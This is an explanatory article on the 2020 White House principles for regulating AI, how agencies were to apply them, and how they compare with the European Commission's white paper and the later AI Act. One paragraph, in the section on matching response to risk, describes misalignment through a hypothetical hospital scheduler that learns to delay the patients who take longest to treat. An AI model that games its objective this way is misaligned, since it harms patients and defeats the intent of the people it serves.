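# The 2020 White House principles for AI regulation and the dispute with Europe

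## What did the White House announce in January 2020, and why did it address Europe?

On 7 January 2020 the White House published ten draft principles for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). They were meant to help US federal agencies decide whether a private use of AI needs a new rule and, if so, what kind. Officials wanted agencies to regulate sparingly, and in the same announcement they urged European governments to do the same. Six weeks later the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published a white paper proposing mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI. The White House finalized its principles in November 2020 in memorandum M-21-06.

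### The offices and the order behind the memo

The draft memo came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies and prepares the president's budget. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant draft regulations before agencies issue them. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, and his deputy, Lynne Parker, presented the principles to the public. Both worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, so several news reports credited OSTP with the principles. The draft itself carried the name of Russell Vought, then OMB's acting director.

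Vought was acting on a presidential instruction. In *Executive Order 13859*, Trump (2019) launched an "American AI Initiative" on 11 February 2019 and gave OMB 180 days to send all agencies a memo on regulating AI. The memo was to inform both regulatory approaches and non-regulatory ones, which address risk without a binding rule, for example through guidance or voluntary standards. It was also to consider ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI while protecting civil liberties, privacy and "American values". Trump required OMB to publish a draft for public comment first. Agencies with regulatory powers would have 180 days from the final memo to send OMB a plan for complying with it. OMB missed its August 2019 deadline, publishing the draft five months after it and the final memo fifteen months after it.

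Although the principles were light, they gave government a larger role than the same administration had wanted two years earlier. WorkScoop's profile *Michael Kratsios* quotes him as saying at a White House AI summit in May 2018 that erecting barriers to innovation "makes the future move overseas". Officials at that time had no intention of creating a national AI strategy, according to MIT Technology Review, whose reporter described the 2020 principles as a U-turn. Kratsios gave a pro-business reason for the change, telling reporters that official guidance would reduce innovators' uncertainty about how their government meant to treat them. He has since become OSTP's director, and at a trade show in January 2026 he still traced the administration's AI strategy to the 2019 order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026).

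### What a memo to agencies can do

American agencies get their power to regulate from statutes. The Food and Drug Administration, which the White House used as its example at the launch, can set conditions for AI in medical devices because Congress gave it authority over medical devices. OMB cannot enlarge or reduce that authority by memo. It can influence how the agency uses its discretion, including whether to write a rule that the statute allows but does not require, how strict to make it, and what evidence to gather first. The whole draft of *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020) therefore guides agencies only "to the extent permitted by law", and an agency must follow the statute if the memo conflicts with it.

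Such a memo places no legal duties on companies, whose obligations change only if an agency later adopts a rule. Under its closing provisions, Trump's 2019 order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

The pressure on agencies is therefore internal, but early reports differed on which office would apply it. MIT Technology Review reported that agencies would have to explain each proposed AI rule to OSTP, which has no authority to block regulations. VentureBeat's *White House urges federal agencies and European allies to avoid overregulation* cited an administration official who said the submissions would go to OIRA. The draft memo supports the second account, because in it Vought assigned the review of significant AI rules to OIRA under a 1993 procedure. The choice of office affects how much weight the principles could carry, because agencies already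 had to get their significant rules through OIRA.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers called the principles "binding" in the title of its report, *White House Releases Binding AI Principles for Federal Regulators*. They bind regulators as a superior's instruction binds a subordinate, but much of the instruction is loosely worded. Agencies "should take into consideration" the ten principles, and Vought used "must" for only a few points, including that agencies must avoid needlessly hampering innovation. The principles are least binding on independent regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress partly insulated from the president's control. Vought named these agencies among the addressees in the final memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (November 2020), but not in the draft.

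The memo covers AI that private organisations develop and use, not the government's own systems, including those of law enforcement agencies such as the FBI. It also focuses on "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialised tasks. In the draft, Vought excluded "strong" or "general" AI as a more theoretical matter. Such AI might match people across many kinds of work or improve its own abilities.

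### The launch, from 7 January to 13 March

The White House released the draft memo on a Tuesday, together with a fact sheet. The memo's ten principles include public trust, participation, risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis, fairness, transparency and safety. Before listing them, Vought wrote that agencies must avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to "such an impossibly ...". Reuters' *White House proposes regulatory principles to govern AI use* quoted the fact sheet as saying that agencies should carry out risk assessments and cost-benefit analyses "prior to any regulatory action on AI".

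In the best-known line of the launch, the White House said that "Europe and our allies should avoid heavy handed innovation-killing models". VentureBeat attributed the line to an OSTP statement, while Global Government Forum's *New US AI principles urge light-touch approach to regulation* attributed it to the fact sheet. Either way, it was an official position. The White House also recommended that Europe consider "a similar regulatory approach".

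On a call with reporters before the release, Kratsios was more diplomatic toward Europe. He mentioned a productive November meeting with Margrethe Vestager, who was about to take charge of the Commission's digital policy, and encouraged the Commission to use the American principles as a framework for the document it was preparing. Asked why the administration feared overregulation when many regulators seemed to be moving the other way, an official pointed to American cities and states. San Francisco had banned facial recognition in May 2019, and the official complained that civil servants there might break the law by unlocking their government-issued phones. The draft memo also invited agencies to consider using federal authority against burdensome and inconsistent state laws.

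Kratsios (2020) also published an op-ed, *AI That Reflects American Values*, at Bloomberg on 7 January, which the White House reposted in part the next day. He wrote that growing concern about privacy, large technology companies and "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere" had led people to wonder whether they must choose between AI and their morals, which he called a false choice. The rest of the piece was mostly about American regulators. Rowe, in *Trump Administration AI principles aim at ensuring public trust*, quotes it as saying that the White House was telling agencies to avoid "preemptive, burdensome or duplicative rules" and to prefer flexible frameworks, since automated vehicles, drones and medical devices call for very different treatment. Kratsios also wrote that regulators should examine whether an AI system's decisions could lead to unlawful discrimination,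 and should consider when to require disclosure that AI is in use.

On 8 January, Kratsios discussed the principles with Nicholas Thompson of *Wired* on stage at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. "If we're too heavy-handed with artificial intelligence, we end up stifling entire industries," he said, according to Polit, who covered the session for the government-technology site MeriTalk. His concern here was industry in the United States, unlike in the "heavy handed" warning to Europe. He added that rules written today may no longer fit the technology in a few years and would then hold it back. He also called it "critical" that any federal framework be fair to everyone it affects, and said that Washington did not have all the answers and should not write rules without public engagement.

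The formal consultation opened a few days later, on 13 January, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020) in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. It set a deadline of 13 March. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020), the country's main business lobby, filed on the last day and praised the administration's leadership on AI. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out to clients that the draft preferred light regulation but did not forbid new rules.

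### Why Europe

While campaigning for the presidency of the European Commission in 2019, Ursula von der Leyen promised that within her first 100 days in office she would propose legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI, as JD Supra reported after her election that July. Her Commission took office on 1 December 2019, so the 100 days would end around 10 March 2020, almost exactly when the American comment period closed. The White House could therefore still hope to influence the text by issuing a warning in early January.

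The Commission could also build on the work of the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI it had set up in June 2018. The group published a first draft of its ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and released the final version on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for developers and users to meet. The guidelines had no legal force, but FERMA, a federation of European risk managers that had taken part in the consultation, expected they could shape future legislation. It compared the EU's ambition for ethical AI with what the EU had done for personal data through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

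That comparison helps explain American interest in Europe's plans. The GDPR, in force since 2018, applies to companies outside the EU when they offer goods or services to people inside it. A similar AI law would also apply to American developers, however much restraint OMB urged on American agencies. Trump's 2019 order had already listed an international environment that "opens markets for American AI industries" among the aims of American AI policy. The White House therefore had a commercial reason to address Europe, and in January 2020 Kratsios added a geopolitical one.

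### Light regulation as an answer to authoritarian governments

At the Web Summit in Lisbon on 7 November 2019, Kratsios accused the Chinese government of "twisting technology" to put censorship over free expression, and warned that countries were still turning to Chinese companies for 5G networks and AI. NTD's *White House Proposes Regulatory Principles to Govern AI Use* quotes the speech. On the January press call, he said that burdensome rules damage competitiveness at a time when authoritarian governments "have no qualms" about using AI to track and imprison their own people. He argued that the best way for America and its partners to counter such uses was to remain the world's centres of innovation, because the countries that develop a technology shape how it evolves. On this view, a European law that slows AI would weaken the democracies as a group as well as Europe's own firms.

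Much depends on whether strict rules reduce innovation on balance. Kratsios asserted that they do, though he had no European proposal yet whose costs anyone could estimate. European officials held the opposite view. "Ethical AI is a win-win proposition", said Andrus Ansip, then a vice-president of the Commission, in *EU unveils ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019). He expected that being known for AI people can trust would give Europe a competitive advantage. Vought conceded part of this in the final memo, writing that regulation which reduces accidents can increase public trust and so support the industry. Once both sides accept that some rules help, the dispute is about which ones, and calling regulation "heavy" or "light" does not settle it.

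The argument also holds only if leading in AI gives a country influence over how others use it. Such influence is plausible in third countries, because a government choosing a supplier for its networks or cameras can avoid Chinese products only if someone else sells good ones. Kratsios raised this worry in Lisbon. Such influence is much less plausible for the abuses he described on the press call, since Beijing does not need American permission, or even American technology, to monitor its own citizens. The administration itself did not rely on leadership alone. In the same week the Commerce Department restricted exports of AI software that analyses satellite imagery, which makes sense only if adversaries can end up using the leading country's technology.

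Kratsios's argument also depended on American and allied AI respecting shared values without much new law requiring it. The evidence in January 2020 was mixed. A study released in December by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, found that many facial recognition systems falsely identified Asian and African people 10 to 100 times more often than white people, VentureBeat reported. California had passed a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras. Kratsios could reply that anti-discrimination law already applied to AI and that his principles told regulators to consider fairness. That is fair, but protecting those values would then depend on regulators using their powers, which the rest of the memo encouraged them to do sparingly.

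Finally, Kratsios assumed that Europe and the United States wanted the same outcome. Both opposed authoritarian surveillance, but they were also competitors, and Europe was behind. "We must have mastery and ownership of key technologies in Europe," von der Leyen told the European Parliament, naming AI among them, in a speech quoted in ITPro's *European Commission's new president pledges action on AI*. Europe could have done everything Kratsios argued for by copying American rules, and still have depended on American systems rather than owning the technology as von der Leyen wanted. One reason Kratsios wanted the rules to match was that he believed the "balkanization" of American and European regulation gave China an opening, according to Digital Liberty, an advocacy site that favours light regulation. But the United States could also have made the rules match by moving towards Europe's stricter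 approach.

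## How were agencies meant to apply the ten principles?

Whatever Kratsios hoped Europe would make of the ten principles, Vought wrote them for American officials who have to decide whether to draft a rule. The final memo gives these officials a list of considerations and a procedure to follow before regulating, much of it in a technical appendix. The ten principles have the same names and order in both versions:

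1. Public trust in AI: promote reliable applications, because adoption depends on trust.
2. Public participation: let people contribute at every stage of rulemaking.
3. Scientific integrity and information quality: rely on sound evidence.
4. Risk assessment and management: decide which risks are acceptable.
5. Benefits and costs: count the full effects on society, including who gains and who loses.
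6. Flexibility: set performance goals and avoid dictating technical designs.
7. Fairness and non-discrimination: ask whether an application adds to discrimination or reduces it.
8. Disclosure and transparency: consider what people need to know about an AI system, including that it is in use.
9. Safety and security: promote systems that work as intended and withstand attack.
10. Interagency coordination: keep policies consistent across government.

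The ten principles formally have equal rank, but Vought asks agencies to balance them so as to "optimize net benefits", which makes cost-benefit analysis the main way to settle conflicts between them.

### From a problem to a rule

An agency first identifies the problem it wants to solve. This might be a market failure, such as when buyers cannot judge a product that its seller understands well. It might also be a threat to privacy, civil liberties or national security. In the final memo, Vought adds that the analysis should state "a clear public policy need for Federal regulation".

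The agency then checks whether federal, state or local rules already deal with the problem, and whether private parties might do so. Sometimes an existing rule is the obstacle, for instance because it assumes a human does the job. Vought encourages agencies to look for such rules and change or repeal them. The final memo also tells agencies to give companies a way to ask how an existing rule applies to AI.

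If the problem remains, the agency works out several possible responses and estimates the benefits and costs of each. It should give the results in money and in physical units, such as the number of accidents avoided, and describe in words whatever it cannot quantify. The analysis should also cover effects on fairness, human dignity and privacy where relevant.

An agency may conclude that existing rules are sufficient, or that a new rule would cost more than it is worth. It can then do nothing, or it can choose a non-regulatory approach. The final memo lists four:

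- Guidance for a particular sector, such as a policy statement or a framework for testing and deployment.
- Pilot programmes and experiments, in which the agency may waive existing rules and collect data on how an application performs.
- Voluntary consensus standards, which companies and other interested parties develop together. Agencies should also consider relying on private conformity assessment, meaning checks by testing, inspection or certification that a system meets set requirements.
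- Voluntary frameworks, including tools, datasets and guidelines for managing risk. The draft did not list these separately.

Some of these approaches set aside existing protections. A waiver, for example, exempts a company from a rule. In the final memo, Vought added that any waiver should be consistent with the memo's principles.

Agencies should consider new regulation "only after they have decided" that federal regulation is necessary. This is best read as meaning that an agency should complete the earlier steps before it starts drafting, since it cannot decide that a rule is necessary without considering one. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* criticised the principles as a checklist that agencies must work through before making any new AI rule. That describes the procedure fairly well, although the principles also apply to non-regulatory approaches, so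 an agency that chooses guidance over a rule should still consider fairness and safety.

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, proposed a simpler procedure in its comments on the draft. An agency would regulate only if it found a specific market failure or other compelling need, and then found that no less intrusive, non-regulatory approach could meet it. The group wanted OMB to make this two-step test central to the memo. Vought did not adopt it, so an official still has to assemble the procedure from the main text and the appendix.

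Little of this procedure was specific to AI. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (1993), had already required agencies to identify the problem, examine existing rules and show that benefits justify costs. It also told them to regulate only where the law or a "compelling public need" required it. Vought acknowledged that his principles reflected longstanding practice. His main additions were the warning against a precautionary approach to AI and a detailed instruction to compare AI with whatever it replaces.

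An agency that decides to regulate must publish its proposal and take comments, as in ordinary rulemaking. Vought also encourages it to publish a request for information before drafting a rule. The rule should specify the result a system has to achieve and leave the design to the developer. Vought calls targeted conformity assessment schemes "essential" to this kind of regulation, so his preference for flexibility does not rule out mandatory checks.

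### Comparing AI with what it would replace

Under the fourth and fifth principles, an agency should compare the risk of an AI system with what would happen without it, not with perfection. It should also consider whether AI would change the type of error and how much risk people tolerate elsewhere. Where AI would do something that no current system does, the agency should consider what would be lost by going without it.

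An invented example shows how much this comparison can help an agency. Suppose the Food and Drug Administration is considering an AI tool that looks for a heart condition in scans. Of 10,000 patients scanned, 100 have the condition, 80 men and 20 women.

| Invented figures | Clinicians | AI tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed cases among the 80 men | 16 | 4 |
| Missed cases among the 20 women | 4 | 6 |
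| All missed cases | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms among the 9,900 healthy patients | 500 | 900 |

The agency cannot reject the tool merely because it misses ten patients, since clinicians miss twenty. Requiring a perfect record would leave ten more people undiagnosed, and Vought tells agencies to avoid that kind of precaution.

The false alarms are harder to judge. The tool finds ten more cases than clinicians do, but it also produces 400 more false alarms. If each false alarm leads to a $1,000 follow-up test, the extra tests cost $400,000. Leaving aside the tool's price and any harm from the tests, the tool is worth using if finding a case is worth more than $40,000. The agency has to supply and defend a value for finding a case, because the comparison only shows how many errors of each kind to expect.

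In the example, clinicians miss 20% of cases in both sexes, while the tool misses 5% of cases in men and 30% in women. The tool therefore lowers the risk for patients as a whole but raises it for women. In the final memo, Vought wrote that if an AI application lessens a risk, regulations "presumably should permit that application", but he did not specify whose risk has to fall. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Finalizes AI Regulatory Framework and Directs Agencies to Develop Plans*, took the memo to direct agencies to approve applications that demonstrably reduce risk. That is stronger than the memo's wording, since "presumably" leaves an agency room to show why a case is different. The seventh principle would also require the agency to consider the gap between men and women. If using the tool broke an anti-discrimination statute, a net benefit across all patients would not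 make it lawful.

If the agency compares the tool only with current practice, it can also miss a better option. Suppose it approved the tool on the binding condition that it be used only for men, and left women's scans to clinicians. The number of missed cases would fall to eight, fewer than under unrestricted approval. The agency could find this option by weighing the costs and benefits of different responses. So an improvement on current practice is a good reason to allow an AI system, but it does not show that the system needs no rules.

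Much also depends on the baseline. A tool that does better than the average clinician may do worse than a specialist, yet still help a clinic that has no specialist. The agency would have to decide which comparison matches how hospitals will use the tool.

### Matching the response to the risk

Vought tells agencies to take a tiered approach, basing how strictly they regulate on the degree of risk and the consequences of success and failure. For lower risks, an agency might educate consumers or require a company to disclose information. For higher risks, the agency should consider the effect on individuals, the setting in which the system will operate, whether a backup is available, and how people can detect and correct errors.

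Neither version lists high-risk uses or sets a threshold between tiers, while the European Commission proposed a test for deciding which uses are high-risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested that OMB should later issue guidelines defining risk further, so that agencies would not reach widely different judgments. Without such guidelines, each agency had to set its own threshold, and two agencies could follow the memo yet treat similar systems differently. Vought asked for consistent methods across sectors but left the agencies to develop them.

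In both versions, Vought warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, its pursuit of its goals "may diverge from the underlying or original human intent" and cause unintended harm. AI researchers call this problem misalignment. It can arise in ordinary systems. For example, software that a hospital uses to shorten its waiting list might learn to put off the patients who take longest to treat. Vought reasoned that existing ways of managing risk remain useful because delegating decisions to people carries some of the same dangers, but he added in the final memo that some kinds of AI may place new demands on those methods. He set out no separate procedure for misalignment, so an agency would deal with it in its ordinary risk assessment. For higher-risk applications, that assessment should include the "capability control methods" available when a system fails.

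### State laws

The memo generally calls for restraint, but it says agencies may use their authority against state laws that are "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" and that prevent a national market from forming. Agencies must also consider how federal regulation would affect state and local action. If a single national standard is not essential, they should consider not regulating at all. This passage is almost identical in the draft and the final memo.

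OMB could not displace state laws by memo. Federal law or regulation can displace state law, which is called preemption, but this requires authority from Congress, and an agency with that authority often needs to issue a rule to use it. An agency could therefore follow the memo by regulating more, if its purpose was to replace conflicting state rules with one national standard. The effect on companies' burden would depend on how strict that standard was.

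The passage's meaning depends on the word "essential", which Vought left undefined even though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked for a definition. The Chamber saw a growing risk of conflicting state rules and thought preemption might be inappropriate only in some industries that states already regulate thoroughly. The Business Roundtable also supported preemption in some cases, but acknowledged that states can test an approach before the whole country adopts it. Later administrations and Congress took up preemption more directly.

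### Review by OIRA

Agencies were to apply the principles themselves, and OIRA would then review their more important rules under Clinton's 1993 order. That order covers "significant" regulatory actions, including those likely to lead to rules that have an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, or that raise "novel legal or policy issues". Brookings expected many AI rules to fall into the second category. OIRA decides which rules are significant and has 90 days to review each one, with a possible 30-day extension, according to Ballotpedia's *Presidential Executive Order 12866 (Bill Clinton, 1993)*. Vought promised that OIRA would let other affected agencies comment during the review.

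This let OIRA question an AI rule that neglected the principles. OIRA had much less opportunity to question inaction, even on a serious harm, because the review begins when an agency takes a step towards a rule.

In January 2020 a White House official told Multichannel News, for its report *CES 2020* (2020), that the principles would not bind independent agencies but that OMB expected them to comply voluntarily. The Federal Communications Commission had done something similar when the Obama administration asked agencies for cost-benefit analysis. Vought put OMB's expectation in writing by addressing the final memo to independent agencies. But Clinton had excluded their rules from OIRA's review, and Vought did not change that. In November 2020 the Federal Trade Commission therefore had guidance from OMB but did not have to send its AI rules to OIRA. Trump later brought independent agencies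 under the review in an order published in the Federal Register (2025), with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

### What agencies had to put in their plans

The agency plans were meant to show OMB how regulators would put the memo into practice. They were due on 17 May 2021, and each agency had to post its plan on its website. The template in Vought's final memo has five parts:

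1. Statutes that direct or authorise the agency to regulate AI specifically.
2. Information about private-sector AI that the agency already collects.
3. Priority uses of AI within the agency's authority.
4. Existing rules, policies or processes that inhibit AI.
5. Planned or possible regulatory actions, with an account of how the agency considered the principles.

The template has a part for barriers to AI but none for harms that existing rules fail to prevent. An agency could mention such a harm under its planned actions, but only if it was already thinking of acting. The first part covers only statutes specifically about AI, so an agency that regulates AI under a general law, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices, could truthfully list none and still have considerable power over AI.

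Only some of the agencies that received the memo had to submit a plan. In the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trump had limited the duty to "implementing agencies" with regulatory powers and let the co-chairs of a government committee on AI decide which agencies qualified. The deadline fell four months into the next administration, which gave Biden's appointees considerable say over the plans, as lawyers at Wiley Rein observed in *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*. Only the health department appears to have responded in detail, according to the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

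### What changed between the draft and the final memo

OMB kept the ten principles and the basic procedure, but changed several passages that affect how an agency would use them.

| Subject | Draft, January 2020 | Final memo, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong" or "general" AI | Expressly out of scope | No express exclusion, though the focus is still on narrow AI |
| Benefits of regulation | No statement that rules can help companies compete | Narrowly tailored, evidence-based rules could help US companies compete |
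| AI that lowers risk | No presumption in its favour | Regulations should presumably permit it |
| Discrimination | Biased outcomes can undermine trust | Adds that uses of AI can violate anti-discrimination statutes |
| Training data | Must be good enough for the intended use | No such requirement |
| Transparency | May include disclosing that AI is in use | Adds helping lay people understand a system and experts understand its decisions |
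| Rules abroad | Promote consistent approaches | Promote compatible approaches and avoid needless divergence from trading partners' risk-based ones |

The draft excluded general AI, so an agency could have argued that a sufficiently general system was outside the guidance. The final memo makes that argument harder, because it drops the exclusion and keeps a statutory definition of AI that includes systems "designed to think or act like a human". The change did not make such systems a priority, and Vought gave no reason for it.

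Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine saw "a slight shift towards possible regulations" in the final memo. The passages on competitiveness and discrimination are good evidence of this, as is a new statement that privacy may require regulation. Other changes made regulation harder to justify, including the presumption in favour of AI that lowers risk and the call for a clear public policy need. Together, the changes gave agencies better arguments for a narrow rule aimed at a known problem, but not for a broad one.

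Business groups got several of the changes they wanted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had asked OMB to promote the guidance to independent agencies, require a clear public policy need and favour technology-neutral rules. It had also distinguished between explanations for lay people and for experts, as the final memo does. Other commenters may have asked for the same things, so the Chamber's letter may not have caused the changes. The Chamber also objected to a warning that AI could favour established companies over new competitors, but Vought kept it.

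The new wording on trading partners is the most relevant to the dispute with Europe. By November 2020 the Commission had published its white paper, which also proposed a risk-based approach. The White House had warned Europe against "innovation-killing models" ten months earlier, but an American agency could now cite OMB's guidance as a reason to avoid needless differences from European rules.

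## How did Europe's white paper differ, and was the American criticism of it fair?

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was a consultation document, published on 19 February and open for comment until 19 May. Europe still had no AI rules for American agencies to diverge from when Vought issued the final memo in November 2020. Much of the paper was about investment. The Commission estimated that some €3.2 billion was invested in AI in Europe in 2016, against about €12.1 billion in North America, and it wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year over the next decade. In the rest of the paper, the Commission concluded that the EU might need a law specifically on AI and described what such a law could require.

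EU law on discrimination, privacy and product safety already applied to AI, but the Commission saw gaps. A breach is hard to prove when nobody can trace how a system reached its decision. General safety law covered products but not services, and a system that keeps learning can become dangerous after it goes on sale. The Commission also feared that member states would fill the gaps separately. Malta had a voluntary certification scheme for AI and Denmark was trying out a "Data Ethics Seal", so companies might face different rules in each country. The White House had a similar fear about American states.

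### Which AI would count as high-risk

The Commission wanted new mandatory requirements only for high-risk applications. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it met two conditions. First, it had to be used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector. The law would list all of these sectors. Second, the particular use had to be likely to create significant risks, such as injury, effects on a person's legal rights or effects that people cannot reasonably avoid.

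The white paper illustrated the second condition with a hospital's appointment-scheduling system. Healthcare might well be on the list of sectors, but the Commission wrote that a flaw in scheduling "will normally not pose risks" serious enough to justify legislation. The qualification "normally" matters because a scheduler that learned to delay the slowest cases could do a good deal of harm, and someone would have to notice this before the system counted as high-risk.

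Some uses would always be high-risk, whatever the sector. The Commission named recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification (such as using facial recognition to pick out people in a public square) and other intrusive surveillance.

High-risk applications would face six types of requirement:

- **Training data:** data broad and representative enough to avoid dangerous situations and prohibited discrimination.
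- **Records:** documentation of the data and of how the developer built and tested the system, so that authorities can trace a bad decision.
- **Information:** a clear account of the system's purpose, limits and expected accuracy. People should also know when they are dealing with a machine.
- **Robustness and accuracy:** reproducible results, and resistance to errors and attacks.
- **Human oversight:** for example, only a person may reject a claim for social security benefits, or a driverless car has a stop button.
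- **Particular uses:** extra conditions for applications such as remote biometric identification.

The Commission thought an "objective, prior conformity assessment" would be necessary to verify that systems met some of these requirements, rather than taking the developer's word for it. The assessment might include checks of the algorithm and the training data. A system that failed might need retraining, and one that keeps learning might need repeated assessments. National authorities would also monitor systems after they went on sale.

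These rules would apply to any company offering high-risk AI in the EU, including American ones. A testing body in the United States could carry out the assessment if the EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement. For other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label. A company could use the label if it met the same requirements or a similar set, which would bind it for as long as it used the label.

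### The two documents side by side

Like the memo, the white paper placed no duties on companies by itself, since it only set out options for a future law. The comparison is therefore between the regulatory systems the two documents pointed towards.

| | Final US memo | European white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Federal agencies; companies only if an agency adopts a rule | Companies that develop or use high-risk AI in the EU, wherever they have their headquarters |
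| When checks happen | Agencies analyse the problem before regulating; any checks on products depend on the rule | Before a high-risk system goes on sale, and afterwards |
| Default when evidence is thin | No new rule until an agency can show a need | For high-risk uses, no sale until the system passes; for others, existing law only |
| Fundamental rights | Agencies weigh them with other benefits and costs, within existing law | A significant risk to rights can make a use high-risk |

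The third row matters most in practice. Vought wanted evidence before a rule takes effect, whereas the Commission wanted it before a high-risk product is released. So if nobody knows how a new high-risk system will behave, it can go on the market under the American approach but is held back under the European one.

That is precautionary, but only for part of the market. The Commission wrote that any legal changes "should be limited to clearly identified problems for which feasible solutions exist", which is consistent with Vought's memo. Both sides wanted regulation to depend on risk and people to have useful information about AI, including, in some cases, the fact that they are dealing with it. Both also saw value in conformity assessment, but Vought let each agency decide whether to require it, while the Commission wanted it for high-risk AI in general.

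### A résumé-screening tool under both approaches

A hypothetical American company sells software that ranks job applicants. At one customer, 500 men and 500 women apply, and the two groups are equally qualified on average. The customer's recruiters would shortlist 100 men and 70 women, while the software shortlists 100 men and 80 women.

Under the final memo, the company has no new duties. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, might consider whether to act. Vought asks agencies to consider whether AI may reduce discrimination "as compared to existing processes", and here it does, because the gap between men and women shrinks from 30 places to 20. That is a reason to leave the software alone or to issue guidance. Guidance is the more likely response anyway, because the agency cannot write binding substantive rules under Title VII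 of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination. A woman who suspects discrimination can still sue the employer.

Under the white paper, the software is high-risk because it is used for recruitment. Before selling it in the EU, the company has to show that it trained the software on representative data, document its methods, state the expected accuracy and provide for human oversight. Even if the software does better than the recruiters, the company must take reasonable measures against prohibited discrimination, and an assessor could ask why 20 fewer women than equally qualified men reach the shortlist.

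The Commission had a good reason not to rely on a comparison with recruiters. It accepted that people are biased too, but wrote that the same bias in AI "could have a much larger effect". A woman rejected by one employer's recruiter may do well with another's, but if 50 employers buy the same software, it may reject her at all of them. An American agency could take this into account, since Vought asks agencies to consider distributional effects, but it would have to look beyond a single employer.

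The European method can also cause harm through delay. If the assessment takes six months, applicants spend those months facing recruiters who are more biased than the software. The Commission proposed nothing like Vought's instruction to count the harm of going without a system. Ideally, a regulator would require the company to test for bias before sale and also count the harm caused by delay.

### Kratsios's two buckets

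Kratsios responded on 20 February, the day after publication, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe’s AI Principles Clumsy* quotes him as saying that the Commission "clumsily attempts to bucket AI-powered technologies" as high-risk or not. He called this "all-or-nothing" and said regulation should work on a spectrum. He said some AI would need "heavy regulatory scrutiny", which the United States was prepared to provide, but much would need little or none.

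He was right that the proposal drew a sharp line. An application just over it would face the new requirements, while one just under it would face none of them. The Commission noted that Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for a finer scale of five levels, from no regulation for the most harmless systems to a complete ban on the most dangerous, but did not adopt the idea.

The rest of Kratsios's description was less accurate. He said that for AI in the lower category "you don't have to do anything", but the Commission wrote that such AI would remain entirely subject to existing EU rules. High-risk systems would not all be treated identically either, since the type and degree of human oversight would depend on how people used them. Kratsios also spoke of sorting technologies, but the Commission was sorting applications, so the same technique could be high-risk in one use and not in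 another. He wanted regulation to be "risk-based and use-based and sector-specific", and the Commission's own two criteria were sector and use.

A spectrum also has a drawback that Kratsios did not mention. Vought's memo set no thresholds, so a company could not know what regulation its product would face until an agency decided. Even a crude but clear line has some advantage if the aim is to reduce innovators' uncertainty, as Kratsios had said in January.

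Aaron Cooper of BSA, a trade association for software companies, told Nextgov it was too early to tell whether the two sides would diverge, because the white paper did not create a regulatory framework. He added that its risk categories "aren't unusual", since the Food and Drug Administration already has special procedures for software in medical devices. That example is a strong answer to the charge of clumsiness, though American law draws such lines one sector at a time, while the Commission wanted to draw them for the whole economy.

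Agustin Huerta of Globant, an IT services company, thought the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines were "far more developed" than the American ones. He thought the US government was too concerned with leading the industry and not concerned enough with protecting people from bias. He also argued that the United States could not regulate AI well without stronger data laws, which it had mainly in healthcare. Huerta's criticisms don't rebut what Kratsios said about buckets, but they cast doubt on Kratsios's suggestion that the American approach was more mature.

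### The complaint that Europe regulated too little

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, had the opposite objection. In *EU Commission publishes white paper on AI regulation 20 days before schedule*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril, pointed out that von der Leyen had promised legislation within 100 days but by day 80 had produced only a discussion paper. He wrote that a draft had discussed a possible ban on real-time facial recognition, but that in the final version the Commission saw no need even for a moratorium. He called the high-risk test "slightly tautological" because it defined high-risk applications as those with significant risks in sectors with significant risks.

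The test is tautological, although the Commission's examples of serious effects give it some content. Kayser-Bril's point about bans was more important. The white paper offered no new category of AI that nobody should sell or use, although existing data protection law already restricted biometric identification, as the Commission explained. A conformity assessment is the wrong tool for a practice that is unacceptable however well the developer documents it. Both his criticism and Kratsios's support a scheme with more than two levels, which would have had room for a ban at the top and lighter duties in the middle.

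### What Europe enacted

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August. The Act has more risk levels than the white paper. According to *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), it bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, puts the strictest requirements on high-risk systems, and has light rules for limited-risk systems and minimal rules for the rest. It also bans police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The legislators thus met part of Kratsios's objection and part of Kayser-Bril's.

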